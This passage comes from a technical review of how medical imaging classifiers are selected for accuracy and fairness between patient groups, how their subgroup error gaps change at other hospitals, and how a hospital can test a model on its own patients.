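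How much of the advantage comes from the fairness method is less clear. FairDi also uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Masroor and colleagues added the components one at a time on two datasets, with women and men as the groups:

| Training | HAM10000: AUROC, gap | PAPILA: AUROC, gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889, 0.013 | 0.843, 0.018 |
| ERM with CutMix | 0.895, 0.037 | 0.914, 0.150 |
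| Stage 1 with CutMix | 0.930, 0.001 | 0.939, 0.029 |
| Full FairDi | 0.956, 0.00003 | 0.957, 0.035 |

CutMix augmentation alone accounts for about 60% of the full method's gain in AUROC over ERM on PAPILA, a set of eye photographs, but less than 10% on HAM10000. CutMix also widened the gap on both datasets, which the fairness components then had to narrow. On PAPILA, the full method finished with a higher AUROC than ERM but a larger gap, so neither dominates the other.

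PAPILA has only 420 images, however, so its gaps are mostly noise. The tiny gap on HAM10000 is also partly luck, since its test set is too small to measure a difference of 0.00003. The last two stages retrain only about 500 weights per layer, yet they raised AUROC on HAM10000 from 0.930 to 0.956. That gain is surprisingly large given that the features didn't change, and it deserves independent replication.

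Rystrøm and colleagues propose OxEnsemble for datasets where a group may have fewer than 100 sick patients. It trains 21 classifiers on top of one shared network, each on a different part of the data. The data held out from each classifier is used to enforce a fairness constraint, for example that the classifier catches at least 70% of the sick patients in every group. The classifiers then decide by majority vote. Because the held-out part differs between classifiers, the ensemble can train on all the data and still check each classifier's fairness on images it was not trained on.

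The main measure is the accuracy that a method achieves while catching a required minimum share of sick patients in every group, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. (Rystrøm and colleagues call this FairAUC, but it isn't an AUROC.)

| Method | Fitzpatrick17k | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Ensembles without the new constraints (two versions) | 57.0% and 58.9% | 69.2% and 69.8% |
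| OxEnsemble | 67.7% | 71.1% |

On HAM10000, most of the 5.4-point advantage over ERM comes from using an ensemble, and the constraints add only 1 or 2 points. On Fitzpatrick17k, the constraints add about 9 points over the better of the two other ensembles, which is stronger evidence that they help. The measure rises when detection improves in the worst-off group, so levelling down can't inflate it. But it doesn't show where these models would lie on a plot of AUROC against the gap.

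Ordinary training (ERM) can be on the front and still be a poor choice, as results from Kurian and colleagues show. On the MIMIC-CXR images, their penalty halved their disparity measure for equalised odds, from an average of 0.254 under ERM to 0.127, and lowered AUROC by 0.007. Five competing methods reduced the disparity to between 0.154 and 0.195. ERM had the highest AUROC, so none of these methods dominates it.

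The disparity measure compares ratios, so a value of 0.254 doesn't mean a gap of 25 points. If one group has a false positive rate of 2% and another has 4%, the ratio of one half alone adds 0.25 to the measure, although the rates differ by only 2 points. Kurian and colleagues also used validation data to choose one threshold for all patients. They didn't test ordinary training with a separate threshold for each group, so we can't tell whether the penalty improved the scores or did something that changing the thresholds could have done without retraining.

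## Choosing one model from the front

A developer can use a Pareto front to discard dominated settings "without loss of optimality" (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026), but the front doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. In the eight-model example, the dominated models are ERM-3 and DANN-2. The other six have AUROCs from 0.800 to 0.840 and gaps in missed illness from 2 to 20 points.

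Discarding dominated models is safe only if the final choice depends just on the measures on the axes. ERM-3 has a lower AUROC and a larger gap than GroupDRO, but it might still rank one group's patients better. A selection rule that uses any other measure should be applied to all eight models.

### Floors and limits

Three common rules need only the two axes. Here they are on the validation results, with the test data kept back for measuring the chosen model:

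| Rule | Setting | Model picked | AUROC, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall AUROC | none | ERM-1 | 0.840, 20 points |
| Smallest gap subject to an AUROC floor | at least 0.83 | GroupDRO | 0.834, 8 points |
| Smallest gap subject to an AUROC floor | at least 0.82 | DANN-1 | 0.828, 3 points |
| Highest AUROC subject to a maximum gap | at most 15 points | ERM-2 | 0.836, 14 points |
| Highest AUROC subject to a maximum gap | at most 10 points | GroupDRO | 0.834, 8 points |
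| Highest AUROC subject to a maximum gap | at most 5 points | DANN-1 | 0.828, 3 points |

The first rule ignores fairness. The opposite rule, choosing the smallest gap with no minimum for performance, would pick CDANN, even though DANN-1 has a much higher AUROC and nearly the same gap. The loss in performance can be much larger. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compared four debiasing methods on predicting people's professions from their biographies. For one method, the most accurate model was right 81% of the time and the fairest model 30%.

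In the same experiment, Han and colleagues selected models by seven rules and scored every selected model in the same way. Each of the four methods ranked first under at least one rule, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the results can make almost any method rank first.

A small change in a floor or limit can also change which model is chosen. Raising the AUROC floor from 0.834 to 0.835 replaces GroupDRO with ERM-2 and increases the gap from 8 to 14 points. The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.013, which is too large to justify setting a floor to the third decimal place. A floor relative to the best model, such as "at most 0.01 below it", is easier to defend because both models are tested on the same patients.

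If the maximum gap is a safety requirement, it makes more sense to apply it to the upper end of the interval than to the estimate. With a standard error of 4 points, GroupDRO's gap could plausibly be as large as 15 points and DANN-1's as large as 10. Under a 10-point limit, the choice then changes from GroupDRO to DANN-1, which barely meets the limit even before allowing for the luck involved in selection.

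### Distance to the ideal point

The fourth rule avoids a cut-off. It imagines an ideal model with the best AUROC and the smallest gap on the front, here 0.840 and 2 points, and picks the real model closest to it:

distance = √( ((0.840 − AUROC) / s₁)² + ((gap − 0.02) / s₂)² ).

The scales s₁ and s₂ say how large a loss on each axis counts as one unit. A dominated model is always further away than the model that dominates it, so the rule always picks from the front. Which model it picks depends on the scales:

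| Scaling | GroupDRO | DANN-1 | CDANN | Model picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both axes as fractions | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.040 | DANN-1 |
| None, gap in percentage points | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | CDANN |
| Each axis divided by the front's range | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.00 | DANN-1 |
| The same, after deleting CDANN | 0.58 | 1.00 | – | GroupDRO |
| 0.01 of AUROC equals 10 points of gap | 0.85 | 1.20 | 4.00 | GroupDRO |

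(The three models not shown are further away than the winner in every row.)

The fourth row is the most awkward because deleting CDANN, which hardly anyone would choose, changes the winner from DANN-1 to GroupDRO. Without CDANN, the front's AUROC range shrinks from 0.040 to 0.012, so each thousandth of AUROC counts more than three times as much. Training one more poor model could therefore change which model a hospital chooses.

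Published versions of distance to the optimum also differ. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) divides accuracy and fairness (one minus the gap) by the best value of each, while *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses raw differences. Zong and colleagues put each group's AUROC on its own axis, with no axis for the gap. A report that a model was selected this way is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the axes, the scales and the ideal point. The approach in the last row of the table seems best, because it states the exchange rate openly and doesn't depend on which other models are in the collection, but the hard part for a hospital is deciding what that rate should be.

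### Minimax Pareto selection

Minimax Pareto selection compares models on each group's performance. It first keeps the models where no group can do better without another doing worse, then picks the one whose worst-served group does best. The first step affects the choice only when models tie on the worst-served group. If two models both give that group an AUROC of 0.82, but one gives the other group 0.84 and the second gives it 0.86, the first step removes the model with 0.84.

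Here are invented group results for the eight models:

| Model | AUROC, group A | AUROC, group B | On the per-group front | On the front with the FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM-1 | 0.868 | 0.818 | yes | yes |
| Resampling | 0.862 | 0.820 | yes | yes |
| ERM-2 | 0.860 | 0.816 | no | yes |
| GroupDRO | 0.846 | 0.824 | yes | yes |
| ERM-3 | 0.842 | 0.828 | yes | no |
| DANN-1 | 0.836 | 0.821 | no | yes |
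| DANN-2 | 0.822 | 0.809 | no | no |
| CDANN | 0.806 | 0.795 | no | yes |

The rule picks ERM-3, which is not on the other front. ERM-3 ranks group B's patients better than any other model, but at a shared threshold its miss rates differ by 18 points between the groups. A shift in scores would explain both facts, and group-specific thresholds might then close the gap. If the hospital can't use them, choosing ERM-3 for group B's sake could leave that group with far more missed illness than group A.

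Applying the rule directly to missed illness doesn't work because a model can get a perfect worst-group FNR by flagging everybody, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness*. They also propose a looser rule that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a cap, because a slightly higher cap sometimes allows a much lower overall error. In the example, requiring an AUROC of at least 0.82 in both groups selects the resampled model. Its overall AUROC is 0.838, compared with 0.832 for ERM-3, but its AUROC for group B is 0.008 lower.

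*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compromises by minimising a chosen unfairness measure only over the per-group front, which rules out pure levelling down. With the FNR gap as the measure, this method selects GroupDRO.

Worst-group performance is a noisy selection criterion. With 200 sick and 1,800 healthy patients in group B, the group's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.018, so ERM-3's lead of 0.004 over GroupDRO is very weak evidence of a real difference. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) shows the problem in a simulation where different models minimize total loss and worst-group loss. Tuning for the worst group helped that group when there were 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could leave the worst group with a higher loss than tuning for total loss did.

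### Three rules applied to ordinary training

The MEDFAIR benchmark tested how much the selection rule matters on real images. For each of 18 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, Zong and colleagues trained ERM models with a range of settings, without any debiasing method. They then selected models by overall performance, by distance to the ideal point and by the minimax rule.

For worst-group AUC (the paper's term for AUROC), the minimax rule had an average rank of 1.49 among the three rules (1 is best), and selecting by overall performance had 2.53, a statistically significant difference. For overall AUC, the minimax rule ranked worse, at 2.29 against 1.56, but this difference of 0.73 was not quite significant. The threshold in the Nemenyi test is about 0.78 for three rules and 18 combinations. Overall AUC fell in about two thirds of the combinations, usually by less than 0.02,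 so a small loss is more likely than none.

Each cell below gives the overall AUC, the worst-group AUC and the gap in AUC, with patients grouped by age:

| Dataset | Selected by overall performance | Selected by distance | Selected by minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI 1.5T, brain MRI | 0.918, 0.875, 0.047 | 0.916, 0.914, 0.014 | 0.912, 0.924, 0.010 |
| COVID-CT-MD, lung CT | 0.739, 0.570, 0.087 | 0.725, 0.600, 0.080 | 0.719, 0.650, 0.089 |
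| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 0.861, 0.806, 0.062 | 0.860, 0.820, 0.058 | 0.864, 0.811, 0.053 |
| OCT, retinal scans | 0.984, 0.983, 0.007 | 0.979, 0.912, 0.059 | 0.959, 0.914, 0.073 |

On the brain scans, the minimax rule raised the worst group's AUC by almost 0.05 and nearly closed the gap between groups. On the lung scans, it raised the worst group's AUC by 0.08 but slightly widened the gap, so someone judging by the gap alone would have seen no improvement.

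On the retinal scans, the rule widened the gap tenfold and lowered the worst group's AUC by 0.07, probably because the validation set was too small. It contained a tenth of the 384 scans. About 23 of those came from patients over 75, and only about three of the 23 belonged to the rarer class (sick or healthy), so the AUC for that age group depended largely on chance.

The rank test counts all 18 combinations equally, which hides where the gains came from. In the two large chest X-ray collections, the minimax rule improved worst-group AUC by less than 0.01 for every attribute. The large changes, good and bad, came from small datasets. The published table also has at least one impossible entry, a worst-group AUC of 0.785 with a gap of 0.249, which would put the best group's AUC above 1, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single row.

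In the brain-scan row, the worst group's AUC of 0.924 is higher than the overall AUC of 0.912. This is possible because the overall AUC also counts pairs of patients from different groups. The two age groups were about equally large and had almost the same share of Alzheimer's disease, so about half of all pairs were within a group and half across groups. The within-group AUCs average about 0.929, so the cross-group pairs must average about 0.895 to give 0.912 overall. The model ranked patients well within each age group but scored one group somewhat too high relative to the other.

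### Equal error rates or the best worst-group result

Selection rules differ because some people want equal error rates across groups, while others want the best possible result for the worst-served group. Martinez and colleagues note that these aims agree on the per-group front when there are only two groups. They can conflict when there are three. Suppose one model's error rates are 10%, 28% and 30%, and another's are 20%, 20% and 32%. The second model has a smaller gap (12 points rather than 20) but a higher error rate for its worst-served group.

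The argument for equal error rates is strongest when patients compete for beds or scans, because worst-group performance can improve while patients in that group fall further behind others in the queue.

The main objection to equalising error rates is levelling down, which makes one group's results worse without improving another's. Diana and colleagues give the example of software that predicts which children are in danger at home. Most of the families are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate to match another's protects no child and takes nothing from the privileged. Equal error rates also conflict with calibration when prevalence differs between groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that no such impossibility theorem applies to aiming for the best worst-group result. That approach still requires choosing an error measure.

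Aiming for the best worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 19.0% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. Since the groups included the outcome itself, much of that loss probably came from accepting more false alarms to catch more deaths, so it isn't a clean estimate of how much accuracy would be lost by making a model fair between demographic groups. Their approach also assumes the labels are trustworthy, but the worst-scoring group may simply have the worst labels.

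Another objection is that the worst group may have little left to gain. For example, the best achievable AUROC might be 0.95 in group A and 0.80 in group B, with model X reaching 0.86 and 0.79 and model Y reaching 0.93 and 0.78. The worst-group rule picks X, so group A loses 0.07 for group B to gain 0.01. *Maximin Relative Improvement* would instead measure how much of the possible improvement over a baseline each group gets. If the baseline is random ranking, group A gets 80% and group B 97% under X, compared with 96% and 93% under Y. This rule picks Y because its lower percentage, 93%, is higher than X's, 80%.

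Comparing each group's AUROC with the best achievable for that group seems fairer when one group's images are harder to read. But nobody knows the best achievable AUROC, and estimates for a small group will tend to be too low because there is little data to train on. The model would then appear to serve that group well because researchers had collected too few of its images.

Zong and colleagues propose prioritizing equality between groups when a model allocates scarce resources, and the worst-group result when it is used for diagnosis. This is a sensible default, but many tools do both. A chest X-ray model that helps diagnose pneumonia may also be used to set the order in which radiologists read scans. Their measure for allocation, the AUROC gap, also doesn't capture how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other, which affects who gets a scarce hospital bed.

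Treating groups equally can mean finding fewer sick patients, even when a clinic can do only a fixed number of urgent scans. Suppose it can do 20, and each of two groups has 15 sick patients. One model directs scans to 9 sick patients in group A and 5 in group B. Another directs them to 6 in each. The second model treats the groups equally but finds 12 sick patients instead of 14, because more of the scans go to healthy people.

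### Gaps that may not need correcting

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to ask how a gap arose before trying to remove it, because some gaps have a clinical cause, such as older patients' additional illnesses. They recommend choosing a model on the per-group front, and their results fit earlier advice to use the most accurate risk estimates with one threshold for all patients. In their experiments, that usually meant choosing ERM or Balanced ERM.

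If one group is harder to diagnose, that may be a good reason not to worsen the other group's results. It is still worth trying to narrow the gap, since better images, more training data or a second reader might help the harder group. The claim that a group is harder to diagnose also needs evidence, such as radiologists' own error rates in each group, because a developer could use it to avoid looking for labelling errors.

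### What to report about the choice

Since the rule can decide the winner, a developer should fix it before opening the test data and publish the date. For the eight models, a short record could read:

- **Rule:** the smallest FNR gap among models at most 0.01 below the best validation AUROC, fixed on 3 March, before anyone opened the test data on 10 March.
- **Reason for the floor:** the clinic's lead radiologist judged a larger loss of AUROC unacceptable for this use.
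- **Chosen model:** GroupDRO, with an AUROC of 0.834 and a gap of 8 points in validation, and 0.829 and 10 points in testing.
- **Results by group in testing:** 15% of sick patients missed in group A and 25% in group B, with false alarms, AUROC, calibration and intervals for each.
- **Rejected alternatives:** ERM-1 (0.840, 20 points) and DANN-1 (0.828, 3 points). A floor 0.02 below the best AUROC would have picked DANN-1.

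The last item lets a hospital with different priorities disagree with the choice. Han and colleagues also recommend publishing the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, from which readers can calculate most other measures. A yes-or-no diagnosis with two groups requires eight counts per model.

Developers should report the chosen model's test results even if it misses its limit. Tan and colleagues classified each method's selected model by whether, relative to ERM, it helped both groups, narrowed the gap at one group's expense, or harmed both. The classifications on validation and test data matched in only 49 of about 90 cases. If the chosen model misses its limit in testing, the developer should still keep the original choice on record, because switching to whichever model passed would turn the test set into a second validation set.

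## Testing whether the front holds in other hospitals

A Pareto front describes how accurate and fair a set of models was on one hospital's patients, and differences between hospitals can change both. The six chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used differ widely. A collapsed lung appears in 28.4% of the images in one and 0.3% in another. Patients over 80 account for 16.0% of the images in Stanford's CheXpert but 0.9% in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

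Equipment and labelling also vary. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) tested a brain MRI model whose AUROC was broadly similar across age, sex and race groups. The main differences were between scanner makers, for two types of scan, and Siemens scanners had dominated the training data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* points out that the CheXpert and NIH teams defined and applied their labelling procedures separately, so the same image might get different labels in the two collections.

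If only the prevalence changes, and the sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, a fixed threshold gives the same FNR and FPR, but the scores are no longer calibrated. "No finding" applies to 10.0% of the images in CheXpert, from Stanford, and 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, so the odds are about six times as high in Boston. A score of 0.3 that was calibrated at Stanford would then correspond to a true frequency of about 72% in Boston.

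Changes in the images alter a model's error rates. In an invented example, a model's raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 1.66 for sick ones, in both groups. At a threshold of 1, the model misses 25% of the sick patients in each group. At a second hospital, the machines produce images that all score 0.1 lower in group A and 0.6 lower in group B, perhaps because staff more often X-ray group B in bed with a portable machine. The model now misses 29% of the sick patients in group A and 48% in group B. The gap grows from 0 to 19 points, but the AUROC within each group is still 0.88. If the groups are equally large and have the same prevalence, the overall AUROC falls only from 0.880 to 0.873.

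### Accuracy carried over more reliably than fairness

Yang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on a merged set of the other five collections. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, they calculated the correlation between the models' results on MIMIC-CXR and on the external data. The correlation for overall AUROC was high in all 16.

The correlation for the fairness gap was much less consistent. For example, it was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age but −0.50 for collapsed lung by sex and race together. It was negative in five combinations and between 0 and 0.5 in three more. So in half of the combinations, a model's gap in Boston was at best a weak guide to its gap elsewhere.

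A high correlation for AUROC means that the better models in Boston were usually still the better ones elsewhere, though they may all have performed worse there. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an ensemble of networks for detecting tuberculosis had an AUROC of 0.999 on validation images from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two external ones. The researchers then removed possible near-duplicates across datasets and retrained the networks, which still reached only 0.733 and 0.678.

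The negative correlations could simply mean that moving to another hospital shifted every model's signed gap by the same amount, not that debiasing backfired. Suppose three models' miss rates at the first hospital are 2, 6 and 10 percentage points higher for sick women than for sick men. At the second hospital, a change in the images shifts each difference by 12 points in women's favour, so the signed gaps become −10, −6 and −2. A Pareto plot shows absolute gaps, so the model that was fairest at the first hospital is the least fair at the second.

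The figure of −0.50 is also uncertain. Its p-value implies about 30 data points, which would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to −0.2 even if the models were independent. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the external comparison uses CheXpert alone. Black women account for 2.6% of its images, and if a collapsed lung is as common among them as in the collection overall, only about 500 of their images show one.

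Models on the original front were often no longer Pareto-optimal on the external data. Yang and colleagues show several examples, including enlarged hearts with race as the attribute. Some of this change would have happened even at the same hospital, because which models end up on a front depends partly on chance. Redrawing the front on a second sample of Boston patients would show how much of the change was due to chance.

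Newer results are similar. *FairGen* (2026) presents a method that generates synthetic medical images to make training data more balanced. On three external collections, the method's accuracy remained competitive, but its fairness results were mixed. Gaps can also be specific to one hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues looked for sex differences in AUROC in five chest X-ray collections and found significant ones only in PadChest, from Alicante in Spain. These differences appeared in 8 of the 54 models tested there, and 7 of those 8 detect enlarged hearts. A fairness test in any of the other four collections would probably have missed them.

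### Splitting an external gap into its parts

Yang and colleagues break the external gap down into the original gap and the effect of the move on each group. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two groups' error rates at the original hospital, and e₁′ and e₂′ their error rates at the new one. Then

e₁′ − e₂′ = (e₁ − e₂) + (e₁′ − e₁) − (e₂′ − e₂).

This holds for any numbers, because e₁ and e₂ cancel on the right-hand side. The external gap is the original gap plus the change for group 1 minus the change for group 2. If both groups' error rates rise by 10 points, the gap stays the same even though the model has become much worse for both.

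In their example, they trained a model on CheXpert with ordinary training (ERM) to predict "no finding" and then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the model labels "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than on CheXpert. This widened the gap by 3.1 points, to 3.2 points, with women worse off.

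The minus sign in the published original gap of −0.1 points probably means that the gap is men's FPR minus women's. If women's FPR was 0.1 points higher than men's at first, the external gap would be 0.1 + 3.1 = 3.2, as published. If it was 0.1 points lower, the external gap would be −0.1 + 3.1 = 3.0, and only the most extreme rounding of all the figures could bring it up to 3.2. In either case, the original gap was negligible, and nearly all of the external gap came from the move.

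The breakdown shows which group the move harmed more, but not why. Yang and colleagues' preprint describes a shift in the operating point, the pair of error rates that the threshold produces. Changes in the images or labels could cause such a shift, and so could the choice of threshold, because the team chose a separate threshold for each dataset by maximising F1. If they did this for the external data too, the higher share of "no finding" images in MIMIC-CXR would have favoured a lower threshold, which clears more patients, including some who are sick.

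In every setting examined, the unequal effect of the move was a significant part of the external gap. A developer who shrinks only the original gap therefore addresses just one of the three terms. In this example, a model that had favoured women by 3 points at Stanford would have had almost no gap in Boston, if the move had affected it in the same way.

### Picking the model with the least demographic encoding

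If the original gap is a poor guide, a developer with data from only one hospital needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules in 42 settings, each a combination of external collection, task and attribute. They first discarded models whose validation AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. They then compared the model each rule chose with the "oracle" model, which is the one with the smallest gap on the external data. A rule's score is the difference between the two models' external gaps, so lower is better. For example, if the oracle model has a gap of 4 points and the rule's model has a gap of 9, the rule scores 5.

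Choosing the model with the smallest original gap worked less well on average than two rules that chose the model with the least demographic encoding, meaning the one whose internal features were worst at predicting the patient's age, sex or race. Among the models with the smallest original gap from each training method, those trained with DANN, an adversarial method that trains a network to discard information about the patient's group, had the smallest external gaps on average. These gaps were significantly smaller than those of ERM.

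The published p-values greatly overstate the certainty. The p-value for comparing the least-encoding rule with the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³, but a rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results can't give one below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every result in one set beats every result in the other. The team seems to have applied the test to 1,000 bootstrap averages per rule, in which case drawing more averages from the same results would have made the p-value even smaller. The 42 settings also share models and images, so they provide less evidence than 42 independent settings would.

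There are at least two explanations for the advantage of low encoding. One is that networks with strong encoding rely on shortcuts, such as treating signs of age as evidence of disease, which stop working when the patients change. The other is that encoding can be measured with less noise than an FNR gap. Every image helps to measure encoding, but only sick patients count towards an FNR gap, and just 3.4% of MIMIC-CXR images show a collapsed lung. Picking the smallest of many noisy gaps therefore tends to select a model whose gap is small by chance. A larger validation set would make the smallest-gap rule more competitive if the second explanation is right, but would do little if the first is.

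The DANN result is not fully separate evidence either, because DANN is designed to reduce encoding and the least-encoding rule therefore probably chose DANN models often.

### Does this justify removing demographic information?

In theory, removing group features can improve accuracy at a new hospital only if the link between group and label is weaker there than at the old one, or absent. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) divides the information in an image into features caused by the disease and features related to the patient's group. An ideally trained ERM model uses the group features only if they help predict the label once the disease features are known. Removing them then discards useful information on any test data from the same source, and if they don't help, the model already ignores them and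 there is nothing to remove.

Jones and colleagues added bias to one group's training data in X-ray, skin and eye datasets by removing images, altering images or changing labels. They then tested on data without the added bias. Adversarial removal gave that group higher accuracy than ERM only when the images had been altered, and only for attributes that a network can easily recognise. For attributes that are hard to recognise, it reduced accuracy in both groups. Since networks can easily recognise sex and age in chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues may have tested removal where it had the best chance of working. However, artificial biases are simpler than real differences between hospitals.

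Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing all demographic information can create new bias. They distinguish two goals. DANN aims for overall matching, which makes the features look the same in both groups as a whole, so the model flags the same share of each group even if one has more disease. CDANN aims for matching within labels, which does this separately for sick and healthy patients.

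On a Dutch census dataset in which they had enlarged the difference in prevalence, overall matching raised the equalised odds difference from 5 to 31 points and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Matching within labels reduced the difference to 3 points, with an AUROC of 0.89. They also ran both on CheXpert, after removing half of the women with the condition to create a difference in prevalence between the sexes:

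| Condition and measure | ERM | Overall matching | Matching within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs: AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fluid in the lungs: equalised odds difference | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Fluid in the lungs: calibration difference | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |
| Enlarged heart: AUROC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart: equalised odds difference | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |
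| Enlarged heart: calibration difference | 1 point | 7 points | 5 points |

(The calibration difference compares how far the average prediction is from the observed frequency in each group.)

On the X-rays, even overall matching roughly halved the equalised odds difference. Parikh and colleagues suggest that methods like this often help because they fail to remove all the information about group membership. A new classifier could still predict sex from the matched features with an AUROC of about 0.6, down from 0.98 under ERM. Both kinds of matching made calibration worse. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, matching within labels also forces the network to represent severe cases in that group like milder cases in the other.

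They also prove that matching within labels still holds when prevalence changes, as long as sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, whereas overall matching generally doesn't. By that result, CDANN should transfer better than DANN, but DANN had the smallest external gaps in Yang and colleagues' tests. Prevalence was probably not the only important difference between those hospitals, and neither method removes everything it aims to.

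*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) comes closest to a 2026 replication. Askari and Golnari took features from existing image networks, erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract, and retrained small classifiers on what was left. Because they intervened on the features, their evidence is stronger than a correlation across models. On CheXpert, patients under 40 had a higher rate of false "no finding" results than the largest age group. With one network, erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With another, it cut the gap from 13.6 to 10.1 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.01.

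The effects on other groups were less clear. With the first network, the gap for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the interval for the change included zero, and the gap barely changed with the second network. The erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear classifier could still identify sex almost perfectly from the second network's features. Askari and Golnari did not test whether the smaller gaps carried over to another hospital.

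*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* extends the evidence to chest CT scans. Adversarial training aimed at age reduced one model's gap in missed diagnoses from 33.3 to 6.9 points and lowered its AUROC by 0.011. This result, too, comes from a single benchmark.

This evidence reasonably supports choosing the model that encodes less demographic information when two models have similar accuracy and similar gaps, but it only weakly supports removing as much of that information as possible. The external evidence comes mostly from one set of chest X-ray experiments, and the better-controlled experiments stayed within one dataset or used artificial bias. When an attribute affects risk, as sex does for breast cancer, the model that encodes it least could be the worst choice.

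### A test on local patients

A hospital can't assume that someone else has tested a model on patients like its own. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's assessment. The procedure below needs the hospital's own images, labels from radiologists who haven't seen the model's output, and each patient's group. The hospital should ask the developer for every model on the original plot, since a model that was dominated on the original data may be on the local front. Before looking at any results, the hospital should write down the selection rule, the threshold rule and the largest gap it will accept.

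**Sample size.** The number of sick patients in each group limits how precisely the hospital can measure an FNR gap. If the true FNR is about 20% in both groups, the approximate requirements are:

| 95% margin of error for the gap | Sick patients per group | All patients per group at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 123 | 1,230 |
| ±5 points | 492 | 4,920 |
| ±3 points | 1,366 | 13,660 |

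These figures are for patients, not images, and apply only to the final test data. If one group has only 100 sick patients, the margin stays at about 8 points or more, however many the other group has. For a rare condition, the hospital can take extra confirmed cases from its archive, but it then has to reweight the sample before checking calibration or any other measure that depends on prevalence. If the sample is still too small, the report should state the smallest gap that the test could have detected.

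In the first run, the hospital uses the developer's chosen model with its threshold unchanged and compares each group's error rates with the original ones, using Yang and colleagues' breakdown. If a group has unusual error rates, its age mix is worth checking. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays from people on Medicare (US public insurance mainly for older people) but only 28% of those from people on Medicaid. Within hospitals, the FPR differed significantly between insurance groups for 116 of 117 models. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, that number fell to 18.

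**Threshold reset.** The hospital uses one part of its data to choose a new threshold and keeps the rest for the final test. For the invented model from the start of this section, the options at the second hospital are:

| Threshold | Sick patients missed, A and B | False alarms, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1.0 for both groups | 29% and 48% | 14% and 5% |
| Reset to 0.6 for both groups | 17% and 32% | 24% and 12% |
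| Reset to 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B | 25% and 25% | 16% and 16% |

Resetting the shared threshold brings the overall miss rate back to about 25% but leaves a 15-point gap between the groups. Separate thresholds restore the original error rates in both groups because the move only shifted the scores. If it had also made sick and healthy patients harder to tell apart in group B, no threshold could have restored both of that group's error rates. If the portable machine is the cause, setting separate thresholds for portable and fixed machines may work better than setting them by group. The hospital then wouldn't need to treat patients differently by age, sex or race.

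The hospital resets every candidate model's threshold by the same rule and redraws the front on the data it used for the reset. It then applies the selection rule it wrote down earlier and measures the chosen model on the data it kept back. A paired bootstrap tests whether the chosen model differs from the runner-up by more than chance. If no model meets the limit on the gap, the hospital can ask the developer to retrain with local images, or it can decide not to use the software.

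In Applied Radiology's *Study Evaluates Issues to Consider When Implementing Medical Imaging AI*, Yang said that models should be updated and tested periodically as data change. How often a hospital can usefully test depends on its size. A hospital with 500 patients per group each month and a prevalence of 10% sees about 50 sick patients per group each month. The standard error of a monthly FNR gap would be around 8 points, so a monthly chart would mostly show noise. Reaching a margin of ±5 points would take about ten months of data.

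Between these tests, the hospital can track the share of patients flagged in each group and the average score for each machine, neither of which requires a diagnosis. Reasons to test early include a sudden change in either measure, a new scanner, a software update or a change in which patients other clinics refer.

Once the software is in use, missed cases become harder to count. A patient it clears may never have another scan, so the hospital will record fewer missed cases than there were. To correct for this, radiologists need to read a random sample of the cleared images in every group without seeing the software's result.
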